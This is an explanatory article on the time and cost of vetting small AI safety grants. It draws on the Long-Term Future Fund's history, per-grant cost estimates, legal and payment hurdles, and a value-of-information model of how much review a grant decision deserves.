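# Grantmaker time as the limit on vetting AI safety grants

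## Small AI safety grants and the people who vet them

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Companies and universities employ many of the people in the field, while others rely on philanthropic grants. Many of these grants are small, such as a stipend for a researcher between jobs, computing power for one experiment, or a first $25,000 for someone who wants to start an organisation. Before a funder pays out such a grant, an evaluator has to vet it by reading the proposal, interviewing the applicant, asking for references, and judging the plan and its risks. The evaluator needs to know the field well enough to tell a promising plan from one that only sounds promising, and people who can do that usually have demanding jobs of their own.

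A few very rich donors supply much of the field's philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directs the giving of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The two had donated more than $4 billion by late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on invited evaluators called recommenders. In the fund's 2025 round, they worked in three separate tracks, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

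EA Funds noted in 2026 that many institutional funders do not consider requests as small as $25,000. EA Funds runs a group of donation funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to help others most. One of those funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), specialised in small requests from 2017 to 2026. Its remit was humanity's long-term future in general, so it funded some work on preventing engineered pandemics, but in its last years it dealt mostly with risks from AI.

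### Who applies, and for what

Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were often individuals who wanted living costs for several months while they did research or trained for a new career. In 2023 the fund published invented but representative applications, which two of its managers, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, had blended from real ones. In one, a physics PhD student asks for $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. In another, a governance researcher with legal training asks for $2,500 for two weeks' work on how antitrust law affects cooperation on safety. In a third, someone with a PhD in machine learning asks for $120,000 for a year's research on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output.

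The real grants look much the same. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists $1,500 to Joshua Clymer to rent graphics chips for experiments in a first technical AI safety project. At the larger end, it lists $121,575 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, for a year's stipend, contractors and other expenses.

Zhang also described the kind of applicant the managers hesitated over. The applicant is finishing, or has just finished, a degree at a leading university and asks for a stipend for six to twelve months to explore a research project. A fairly prominent researcher is mentoring the applicant and likes the project, but the fund's managers don't like it. The applicant shows real interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. A stronger track record would help the application, and any sign of deceit would hurt it. Managers can see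 a track record on a form, but signs of deceit are harder to find without talking to people who know the applicant.

### How the fund decided

LTFF managers first rejected the applications that were clearly unsuitable, which were 153 of the 825 that arrived in the eleven months to March 2024. Each of the rest went to one manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. If the average was above a threshold, the fund approved the grant.

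One application that divided the managers came from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that has built or maintained about 15 websites and other projects, many of them for newcomers to AI safety. It was for $99,330, to cover a year's pay for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time staff, plus software and web domains. The principal investigator strongly supported it. Two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced, because they thought the group might be taking on too many projects and that newcomers who met the field through mediocre websites might think less of the field. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, was not especially keen on any single project but had heard from many people whom the group had helped. The managers voted, and the grant passed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards approving a grant when one manager was very excited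 and the others neutral, on the theory that relying on individual enthusiasm leads to more of the rare big successes than relying on consensus.

Sometimes the managers didn't know enough to judge a proposal themselves. For a $17,000 top-up to a researcher studying the security of new biotechnology, Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both were positive, but Zhang still reported having to defer to them more than was comfortable, partly because the work carried downside risk, meaning it could do harm beyond wasting the money. The grant was about half the usual size, but vetting it took time from one evaluator and two outside experts.

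The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) shared some managers with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and used the same scoring method. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, reviewers with other expertise, mainly in charity law, checked each approved grant, and nearly all of them passed. The applicant then heard the result and the money was paid out. For Alignment Ecosystem Development, the money went through a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and administers funds on a project's behalf. The LTFF's timetable for a fixed round in early 2025 allowed about six weeks from the deadline to the decisions and another month for most of the payments.

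The LTFF used the threshold on the average score as its working version of a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant. The threshold depended on how much money was available. It was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, when a shortage of donations raised it to 2.9. The same evaluators could therefore fund a proposal one year and reject it the next. Zhang estimated that a typical student application like the one above would have just passed at 2.0 and fallen slightly short at 2.5.

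Managers scored applications roughly, mostly trying to estimate how likely a grant was to clear the threshold, and took less care over those that were obviously above or below it. This saved time, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how much better the best grants were than the merely acceptable ones. Borderline applications were not concentrated among the large requests. The fictionalised borderline cases in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* range from $6,000, for someone with a full-time job in industry to do research at weekends, to $175,000 for three years of doctoral work.

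A funder can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a grant it should not have made, such as a stipend for a researcher whose former supervisor would have warned of fabricated results if asked. A grant that fails is not necessarily a false positive, since funders of early-stage work expect most of their grants to return little or nothing and count on a few large successes to make up for the rest. A false negative is a grant the funder should have made but refused or never considered. ACX Grants, a small-grants programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, probably produced some in 2025, when it funded 42 of 654 applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says the programme turned away some good ideas because it could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. Nobody knows how many of those would have succeeded, because refused projects often never happen.

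### Growth on part-time hours

In mid-2020 the LTFF had five managers and ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. In 2021 a new chair took over and opened the fund to applications at any time. The number of applications then grew quickly.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | about $34,600 |
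| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.4 million | about $38,000 |

The fund spent seven times as much in the second period as in the first, but the average grant hardly changed in size. It made nearly eight times as many grants, and somebody had to judge each one. Acceptance rates changed with the funding bar. From January 2022 to April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of applications, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*. Over the following eleven months it accepted 19.3%. Over its whole life the LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts Coefficient Giving's grant to a single organisation, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, at $36 million.

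Most fund managers did this work alongside other jobs, typically for 3 to 10 hours a week and perhaps less by 2023. In 2023, EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Parikh. Managers who left generally wanted to concentrate on their main jobs, and temporary guest managers filled some of the gaps. EA Funds announced in 2023 that the chairs of the LTFF and a sister fund, who had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff, would step down over the next several months. Some of the people evaluating small grants therefore also worked for the field's largest funder. By the spring of 2024, Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time, with a focus on the LTFF.

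The LTFF used part-time grantmakers partly to save money, but also because it wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their week on the kind of work it funded, such as technical research or running organisations, and who would lose touch with that work if they became full-time grantmakers. This made the service slow and uneven. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, but the average over the fund's history was 54 days, because a small number waited very long. By 2023 only one manager looked at most applications, with the chair as a second reviewer. The collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to similar causes, led more people to apply and made each decision harder because less money was available. In 2025 the fund went back to fixed rounds, partly to make better use of what it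 called its "limited evaluator attention".

Economists would call one of these shortages the binding constraint if easing it slightly would let the funder do more good. *EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous 2019 essay, argued that the constraint was evaluators' time. It described a start-up that approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its answer from November to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. If the project was good, more evaluator hours might have got it funded, but more money would not have. The LTFF was in the opposite position in the summer of 2023. Its managers had already scored applications that they would have funded a few months earlier, and a donation would have let them fund some of those right away.

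### The closure and the new fund

The LTFF announced that it was closing on August 11, 2026, the date that the forum page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives for the launch of its successor. Parikh, who led the LTFF by then, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had other work they thought more valuable. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh, such as those to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to politics, also took up disproportionate time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Other funders had by now set up their own high-volume programmes, and Parikh doubted that evaluator hours were the main obstacle to spending billions well. The successor took a new name because Parikh thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its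 own reputation.

About $3.7 million remained. Roughly $0.9 million went to the successor as a seed grant, and the managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. The LTFF planned to send most of that through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Habryka on which funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants. This included about $2 million for the platform's first round, with recommendations due by October 22, 2026.

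That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, covers much of the same ground, but EA Funds promised it a full-time team. At launch, the team included Lowe Lundin, the head of fund, who had previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and Loïc Watine, who directs all of EA Funds. EA Funds was also hiring an associate program officer to spend more than 80% of the job on grantmaking, and Parikh stayed on as an adviser. Grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, so the new evaluators will face many small requests, as the old ones did.

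The new fund will also find projects in the same way, by taking applications from anyone at any time. This makes it mainly a passive grantmaker, one that judges the applications it receives. EA Funds argues that an open call turns up projects that nobody would have thought to request. An active grantmaker decides what projects should exist and looks for people to run them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), for example, describes unsolved problems in AI safety that "no one owns" and calls for founders to take them on. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* puts the funding at up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. An evaluator on such a programme can spend weeks on one team and still use only a small fraction of the budget.

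EA Funds declined to promise response times at launch and warned that they would be longer at first, while the team settled in. It said it would publish figures in its quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a guide for donors, lists the new fund as one that its staff have not yet evaluated.

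## What it costs to vet one grant

Each grant that a small AI safety fund makes costs roughly $2,000 to $5,000 to vet and administer, according to published estimates. That covers evaluators' hours and the staff time needed to check documents, draw up agreements and send the money. Managers and staff based these figures on memory or quick calculations, and they did not all count the same things. Most of the work they describe is about the same for a $5,000 grant as for a $150,000 one.

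### From the first read to the follow-up

The first read takes little time per application, but someone has to do it for everyone who applies. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022) that ACX Grants received 656 applications in its first round and had $1.5 million to give away. At fifteen minutes each, reading them all once would take 164 hours. Many were also hard to judge from the text alone. Alexander found that applicants often used nearly all their space to explain why a problem was bad and left two or three sentences for what they would do about it.

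Investigating an applicant whom nobody at the fund knows takes the most time. Oliver Habryka estimated in 2019 that contacting the person, holding interviews, collecting testimonials and thinking through the case took at least 5 extra hours, and often 10, if the plan needed considerable skill, as most did. An applicant whose work the managers had already seen took far less time. Habryka thought he learned more from working with someone on a problem for a few hours than from an interview, in which the applicant tries to look competent and the evaluator tries to see past that. The hours therefore depended more on how well the managers knew the applicant than on the size of the grant requested.

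A thorough investigation can also need several kinds of knowledge. A panel of biologists Alexander had recruited told him that the science behind one project was sound. Then a friend who invests in start-ups asked why the team needed Alexander's money. An incubator known for funding its teams well had backed the team a few years earlier, and an impressive executive named in old reports was missing from the recent ones. The friend guessed that something had gone wrong. The biologists had not looked into any of this, and the same question could arise over a grant of any size.

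The same is true of downside risk. Even a cheap project can noticeably speed up AI progress or amount to "safety-washing", which encourages complacency by making a dangerous system look safer than it is. Evaluators at the ARM Fund try to screen out both kinds of project.

Managers save time where they can. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed in 2023 that they explicitly estimated costs and benefits for only 5% to 20% of grants, partly because a manager often handled several similar applications and didn't need to repeat the calculation.

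The application then gets a second opinion. In an online Q&A that Zhang hosted in September 2023, managers said that two or three people usually scored each application, and more did if it was close to the funding bar or the grant was large. A second opinion takes longer when the second person trusts the first less. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from 2021 to 2023, gave most of these second opinions herself. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she reported that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. If she didn't trust a newcomer's summary, she felt she had to reread the whole application.

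Some of this work grows with the size of the grant, mainly because large requests usually come from organisations. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's essay, said new organisations with substantial budgets took especially long to evaluate. The LTFF therefore found it easier to fund individuals, and it tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of organisations.

Follow-up work grows too, because someone who gets a stipend to change careers may never need a second grant, but an organisation will come back every year. In a Long-Term Future Fund Q&A in December 2020, Habryka said that the fund could not assess an organisation's results well enough to justify giving it $1 million, or even $500,000, year after year. Adam Gleave, another fund manager at the time, agreed that the process was too light to hold large grantees to account, but he was more hopeful that the fund could expand to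 do it.

### Counting the hours

Habryka made his estimate after a funding round in which the LTFF received almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants, worth a little under $1 million. A critic had objected that managers ought to have time to vet people they didn't already know. Habryka replied that doing this for 100 applications would have added 250 to 500 hours of work in a month. But at 5 to 10 hours each, 100 applications would take 500 to 1,000 hours. His figure is right for the roughly 50 applications he thought would survive a first screening, but he then halved it again to allow for that screening, and concluded that the job would occupy about two people full-time.

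He said the round already took 80 hours for overheads, which brings the total for 50 applications to between 330 and 580 hours. At 160 working hours a month, that is about 2 to 3.5 people working full-time for a month. The LTFF had a board of five, nearly all of whom had other jobs.

The fund made 23 grants, so the 250 to 500 hours come to 11 to 22 hours per grant, including the time spent on applicants it turned down.

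Habryka later gave figures for the work the managers actually did. He said in the 2023 question session that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. Assuming a full-time year is 2,000 hours, that is 3,000 hours, or 12 per grant. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, so each took about 3.4 hours on average. The fund rejected some of them almost at once, so the serious candidates must have received more time than that, but a typical one is very unlikely to have received 10 hours beyond the first read and the second opinion.

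In the same discussion, Habryka guessed at figures for a team at Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, that builds communities of people working on long-term risks. He thought it made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That is 31 to 46 staff hours per grant, about three times the LTFF's figure. Some of those hours must have gone to other duties, so the gap in vetting time was probably smaller.

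The LTFF turned down about 70% of applicants in the year to March 2023. If every application had taken the same time to review, about 70% of review time would have gone to applicants who received nothing. The true share was lower, because hopeless applications are quick to reject.

SoGive, a British research organisation that advises donors, is a much smaller funder. Its 2022 pilot round was for many kinds of charitable projects, but not technical AI safety. Of 26 applicants, 18 had a first video call, 7 had a second, and 6 met the bar for funding. That made 25 calls, 13 of them with applicants SoGive did not fund. Its staff also held two rounds of team meetings and wrote feedback to everyone they rejected, which they found emotionally tiring. They concluded that the first call had been very informative and the second had changed little, so next time they would probably hold only one.

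A higher funding bar increases the time grantmakers spend per grant, because they review more applications for each one they fund. Suppose the LTFF still spent 3.4 hours on each application after its acceptance rate fell. It received 825 applications and made 141 grants from May 2023 to March 2024, so the time per grant would have risen from 12 hours to about 20.

### Putting a price on the hours

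Habryka also estimated the cost of the staff who processed the grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism did this work at the time, and he guessed that it occupied one and a half people. For each person, he counted the $150,000 a year they could have earned elsewhere, plus $18,000 in tax on a $60,000 salary. The total was $252,000 a year. EA Funds was making fewer than 100 grants a year, so he put the average overhead at $2,000 to $3,000 per grant. The extra cost of one more grant would be lower, perhaps $1,000 to $2,000.

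Much of that figure comes from counting all of the lost outside salary. One reader argued that the cost to good causes was only the salary the charity paid plus whatever the person would have donated from a better-paid job. If the person would have donated 10%, the total falls to $112,500 a year, or a little over $1,100 per grant. Another reader calculated that Habryka was valuing an hour at about $85, which implied 12 to 24 hours of work for each additional grant, and thought the known tasks couldn't explain that much time. Habryka lowered his estimate to about $1,000 later that year, after the charity handled more grants than he expected.

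Sam Deere, who worked at EA Funds, estimated an even lower staff cost of $750 per grant by dividing about $90,000 of staff costs by about 120 grants a year. Unlike Habryka's figure, this left out what the staff might have earned elsewhere. Deere separately valued each manager's time at $500 to $1,000 per recommended grant, or $2,000 to $4,000 for a team of about four, although the managers were then donating their time. At $85 an hour, each manager would have spent 6 to 12 hours per grant.

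Adding Deere's two figures gives $2,750 to $4,750 per grant. Vetting cost less at the LTFF's later pace, where twelve hours at $85 an hour comes to about $1,000, and Deere's $750 for staff brings the total to about $1,800. A round figure of $3,000 is between these estimates. The table shows what share of a grant each amount would be if the cost were the same for grants of every size.

| Size of grant | Vetting costs $1,800 | Vetting costs $3,000 | Vetting costs $4,750 |
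|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 36% | 60% | 95% |
| $25,000 | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| $150,000 | 1.2% | 2% | 3.2% |
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The bottom rows are too low, since a $1 million grant usually goes to an organisation that needs more checking. But vetting would have to cost $120,000 to take up 12% of a $1 million grant, the same share as for a $25,000 grant at the middle estimate. At $85 an hour, that is about 1,400 hours, or most of a year's work for one person.

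A fund can hide this difference by giving small grants less attention. In the year to March 2023, the LTFF gave out about $6 million per full-time equivalent. Habryka had guessed in 2019 that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing grants and gave out at least $100 million a year, or $5 million to $7 million per person. The ratios are similar, although Zhang thought Open Philanthropy's grants for long-term risks were typically 10 to 20 times as large as the LTFF's. The LTFF could keep up only by deciding on each grant in about 12 hours.

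At $85 an hour, the 250 to 500 hours that Habryka thought impossible in 2019 would have cost $21,000 to $43,000, or 2% to 4% of a round worth about $1 million. The wage bill therefore did not stop the LTFF from vetting more thoroughly. Habryka's explanation was that very few people had a record of good judgement in the field, and nearly all of them had other full-time jobs. An hour of their time may have been worth far more than $85.

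### Legal and payment work

A grant from one registered charity to another is the simplest kind to pay. The recipient already has legal status, accounts and a board, and a government agency has accepted that its purposes are charitable. Founders Pledge's *Impact-first grant-making* describes checking a recipient's registration documents, recent accounts, a recent annual report and the names of the people in charge. An established charity can send all of these in an afternoon. A physics student who wants $7,500 to try AI safety research has none of them, so somebody has to find another way to establish who the student is and why the payment counts as charity.

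US tax law is strictest with private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. A foundation that gives money to an organisation that is not a public charity generally has to exercise "expenditure responsibility" or owe a tax on the grant. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, this means having procedures to ensure that the grantee spends the money only on its stated purpose, collecting full reports from the grantee, and sending detailed reports to the IRS. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* explains that when a foundation funds individuals for study or research, it must choose them objectively and without discrimination, under procedures the IRS has approved.

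Public charities, which raise money from many donors as the LTFF did, have more freedom, but they still have to make sure the money serves a charitable purpose. The Council on Foundations' *Corporate Foundations and Grants to Non-Charities* recommends that they follow most of the expenditure responsibility steps anyway when they fund something that isn't a charity, so they have a record of what they did.

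Grants to companies and policy projects need further legal checks. If a charity funds a company, it has to show that the grant pays for something of public benefit and does not simply enrich the owners. US charities cannot support candidates for office and can lobby only within limits, so a lawyer may need to read a policy project's plan line by line. This work is not much easier for small grants.

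Alexander ran into these limits when the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to send out the money for ACX Grants. The charity would not handle some of the grants, including those for activism and one for a researcher who wanted time off to reconsider a career, because they would have been hard to explain to the government. Alexander had to pay those himself. Parikh described a similar problem in the LTFF's last years in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, writing that he had gradually begun to shape which grants he would consider around what the charity's operations could handle. By then legal work was affecting the choice of grants as well as the cost of making them. He added that EA Funds and its parent charity were working on better processes for the new fund.

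Vetting can also delay applicants' grants. EA Funds paused its grantmaking for two months from June 1. It warned beforehand that anyone recommended for a grant by that date had to complete the legal checks by June 10 or wait until payments resumed in August. Afterwards, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* said that the LTFF and a sister fund were prioritising registered charities "for operational reasons", and asked individuals and other organisations to allow extra time.

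Sending the money is also a nuisance. PayPal charged Alexander 2% to 3%, or at least $1,000 on a $50,000 grant, one of the few costs that rise in proportion to the amount. Banks sometimes capped transfers below the size of the grant, asked for forms by post, or insisted that a recipient's account did not exist.

Payments abroad can be harder still. *Lightcone Commons* warns applicants that in Habryka's experience it is nearly impossible to send grants to Russia or India. An applicant in India replied that the Indian law on foreign donations does not cover payment for services, so the platform might hire a researcher under contract instead of making a grant. Habryka said he would look into it. Someone has to spend time finding the answer, but it could save time on later grants to India.

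Very small programmes can avoid nearly all of this. The writer Nadia Asparouhova ran Helium, a programme of $1,000 grants, without forming a legal entity. She made the grants as personal gifts, mostly through payment apps, and had no paperwork. She warned that this worked because the total was small, and that anyone giving larger amounts would have to think about gift tax.

On Lightcone Commons, funders pay 2% of each grant to the evaluators who recommended it and 3% to the platform, which covers legal checks, contracts and payments if the funder wants them. On a $25,000 grant, the platform receives $750, the same as Deere's estimate of staff costs, and the evaluators receive $500, enough for about six hours of work at $85 an hour. On a $1 million grant, the two fees would total $50,000 at these rates, but funders who give large amounts pay lower rates. If the cost of vetting is mostly fixed,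 fees on the platform's large grants subsidize the vetting of small ones.

The total of 5% is close to what Habryka had said an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, would need. He ran it in 2023, and it distributed around $10 million in one round. It paid five evaluators honorariums of $20,000 and took about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He later said he would want about $500,000 a year to run such rounds again, which is 5% of the money distributed if there is one round of that size a year. Evaluators on the new platform should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started, and then 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round.

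### How science funding compares

Government science funders have much larger budgets and rely on peer review, in which other researchers in the field judge each proposal. Studies of the cost of peer review usually include applicants' time, which estimates for AI safety funds leave out.

Most of the cost is applicants' time. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, attributed about 85% of the total cost at Australia's main funder of medical research to applicants, and the rest to reviewers' time and the funder's administration. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed researchers who had applied to the same funder and found that an average proposal took 34 working days to prepare. The 3,727 proposals in that year's round took about 550 working years, at a salary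 cost of A$66 million. About one in five succeeded, so applicants as a group spent around 165 working days for every grant awarded.

American researchers reported somewhat less work. For *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015), Ted and Courtney von Hippel surveyed astronomers and psychologists who had applied for federal grants. The lead researcher spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal and the co-investigators another 55. If one proposal in five succeeds, that is about 850 hours of applicants' time per grant.

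Such totals depend heavily on how researchers price the time. Richard Gordon and Bryan Poulin (2009) calculated that an application to Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) cost C$40,000 to prepare and review. They argued that it would be cheaper to give every qualified researcher a basic grant of C$30,000 without a competition. Sjoerd Roorda replied in the same journal that the real cost was less than 5% of the proposed grant. The Australian figures are a better guide than either Canadian total because they come from a survey of how long people said they worked.

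The LTFF asked much less of its applicants. According to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, applying takes less than an hour. At that rate, the 878 people who applied in the year to March 2023 would have spent under 900 hours in total, compared with about 3,000 for the evaluators. Even if each applicant had taken four hours, the total would have been around 3,500 hours, or roughly 14 hours for each grant the fund made, compared with 165 working days per grant in Australia.

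A short form saves applicants a lot of time, but it can leave more for the evaluator to find out. SoGive copied EA Funds' form so that people could reuse their applications. The form did not ask applicants how their work would lead to results, how they would know if the project had failed, or what harm it might do, so SoGive's staff asked these questions in every call. They thought they could have saved time by putting the questions on the form. Each applicant, including the 20 whom SoGive did not fund, would then have needed a little longer to apply.

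## When an extra hour of review is worth its cost

An extra hour of review helps a funder only if it might change the decision. For example, phoning a referee is no use if the evaluator would approve the grant whatever the referee said. In economics, the value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after learning more. Review is worthwhile when that value exceeds the value of the best other use of the evaluator's time.

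### A model of a single decision

Suppose an applicant asks for G dollars, and each dollar would do v units of good. One unit is the good a dollar does at the funding bar, which is also what the funder could get by spending it elsewhere. A $25,000 grant with v = 1.5 does as much good as $37,500 spent at the bar, a gain of $12,500. With v = 0.6, the same grant does as much good as $15,000 spent at the bar, a loss of $10,000.

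The evaluator doesn't know v, but after a first read has a best guess, m. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far off that guess is likely to be. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, v has about a two-thirds chance of lying within σ of m. A funder who had to decide at this point would make the grant if m was above 1 and refuse it if below.

Review gives the evaluator a second estimate of v, with an error of its own. Let τ be the standard deviation of that error, so that a careless review has a large τ. The evaluator then averages the first guess and the review, giving the review a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²). A vague guess moves a long way in response to a precise review, and a confident guess hardly moves after a poor one. The evaluator can't know beforehand which way the estimate will move, but can work out the typical size of the move:

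s = σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

The move matters only if it carries the estimate across the bar. Let d = |m − 1| / s, which is the distance from the guess to the bar, counted in typical moves. The value of the review in dollars is then

G · s · [φ(d) − d · Φ(−d)]

Here φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at distance d from its centre. Φ(−d) is the share of the curve's area beyond d on one side, which is also the chance that the review reverses the decision. The part in square brackets is about 0.4 when the guess is exactly at the bar and falls quickly towards zero as the guess moves away.

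This example assumes a five-hour check with σ = 0.5 and τ = 1. The figures are invented because the accuracy of real reviews is hard to measure. They give the review a weight of one-fifth and make s about 0.224. If a $25,000 grant is exactly at the bar, half of all reviews will raise the estimate, to about 1.18 on average, and the funder will make the grant. The other half will lower the estimate, and the funder will spend the money on something else at the bar. The average gain across both outcomes is about 9 cents per dollar, or $2,230.

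If m = 1.5, the same check is worth about $25. The combined estimate would fall below the bar only if the review's estimate of v were below −1, meaning that the project would do harm. About one review in 80 gives an estimate that low.

The table gives the value of the five-hour check for other grants. The check is worth the same whether the guess is above the bar or equally far below it.

| Best guess before the check (m) | $5,000 grant | $25,000 grant | $150,000 grant | $1 million grant |
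|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $450 | $2,230 | $13,400 | $89,000 |
| 0.9 or 1.1 | $240 | $1,200 | $7,200 | $48,000 |
| 0.75 or 1.25 | $74 | $370 | $2,200 | $14,800 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | $5 | $25 | $150 | $990 |

At $85 an hour, the five-hour check costs $425 and is worth doing for a grant at the bar if the grant exceeds about $4,800. If an evaluator's hour is worth $500, the check costs $2,500 and the break-even size rises to about $28,000. The right hourly rate depends on how scarce evaluators are, but at either rate, grant size alone is a poor guide to whether to check. Raising the guess from 1 to 1.25 lowers the value of the check as much as cutting the grant from $150,000 to $25,000.

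### How long to keep going

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between five hours and none. Suppose each hour brings fresh evidence of the same quality, so that five of them add up to the check above. For a $25,000 grant, the total value of the review would grow like this:

| Hours of review | Grant at the bar | Grant with m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,090 | less than 1 cent |
| 5 | $2,230 | $25 |
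| 10 | $2,880 | $120 |
| 20 | $3,530 | $310 |
| Perfect knowledge | $4,990 | $1,040 |

For a grant right at the funding bar, the first hour of review is worth more than half as much as the next four hours combined, and each later hour adds less. An evaluator whose time costs $85 an hour should stop after about eleven hours, and one whose time costs $500 an hour should stop after about one. At $500 an hour, a one-hour check gains $1,090 and costs $500, while a five-hour check costs more than it gains.

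For the grant with m = 1.5, no amount of review in the table is worth its cost, even at $85 an hour. The first hour is nearly worthless because it can't move the estimate far enough to change the funding decision.

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula for a company that can test a product change on some customers before deciding whether to adopt it. It proves that, unless the first guess is exactly at the bar, the value of the evidence is flat at first as the test grows, then climbs steeply, then levels off. A company should therefore run either a fairly large test or none.

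In one example, a firm with 1,000 business units expects a change to cut revenue by 5%, but is unsure enough to consider a test. If testing on all 1,000 units would cost 0.1% of revenue, the best plan is to test on about 430. If it would cost 1%, the best number is about 110, and at 5% the firm should simply drop the idea. Under a standard statistical rule for choosing the size of a test, the firm would test on about 890 units every time, because the rule doesn't account for cost. A fund that gave every serious applicant the same ten hours would make a similar mistake.

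In practice, extra hours of review also tend to turn up some of the same information. An applicant who exaggerates their part in an earlier project will probably do so in both the first interview and the second. SoGive's second video calls, which changed little, fit this pattern. This overlap makes returns fall faster than in the table, unless the evaluator switches to a different kind of evidence, such as a former supervisor's account.

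Research on peer review also suggests using small numbers of reviewers. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models academic conferences and finds that three or fewer reviews per paper is best in most cases. One is enough when reviews are almost perfect, or so poor that a few more barely help. *Peer-review under review* (2018), a study of applications for telescope time, found no obvious best panel size, though larger panels gave more reproducible rankings. It cites a 2015 study by Snell that recommended five reviewers per application, beyond which consistency improved only slightly.

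*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) presents another model of conferences, in which one or two full reviews rank submissions as well as three do. It still recommends three for the finalists, so that a majority can settle a dispute about whether a submission has a serious flaw. The model includes no submissions with such flaws, so it can't show what the third review is worth. A grantmaker's second opinion may likewise be most useful for the rare application with a hidden problem.

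### Marginal grants and unknown applicants

Zhang argued for short reviews in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, written in 2022 after a few months as a part-time grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund and elsewhere. Clearly good and clearly bad grants need little time because the right decision is already clear. Some grants are marginal because they could turn out either very good or very harmful, and these may deserve a long investigation. But Zhang thought that most marginal grants were low-stakes, so more work would only show them to be just above or just below the bar.

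In the model, these two kinds of marginal grant have the same m but different σ. For a low-stakes $25,000 grant at the bar with σ = 0.1, the five-hour check is worth about $100, well below any plausible cost of the evaluator's time. With σ = 2, it is worth about $17,800. The $2,230 in the earlier example therefore depends on the evaluator being fairly unsure about v, and a funder that used that figure for every borderline grant would spend too long on many of them.

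Zhang added that investigation usually fails to settle even the high-stakes cases. One manager at the fund has doubted that anyone can be more than about 60% or 70% sure that work aimed at the long-run future will do more good than harm. For example, no number of references will settle whether a line of safety research will also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. The model represents this with a large τ. At τ = 20, the value of the check on the high-stakes grant would fall from $17,800 to about $2,000.

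Zhang also argues that an evaluator's time could be better spent finding one more excellent project than sorting many mediocre ones correctly, because the best grants looked far better than the marginal ones even beforehand. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 essay addressed to a new grantmaker, illustrates the difference with numbers. Moving $1 million from a project at the funding bar to a new one that does ten times as much good per dollar gains the equivalent of $9 million. Stopping a $1 million grant that would have done half as much good as one at the bar gains the equivalent of $500,000, or one-eighteenth as much.

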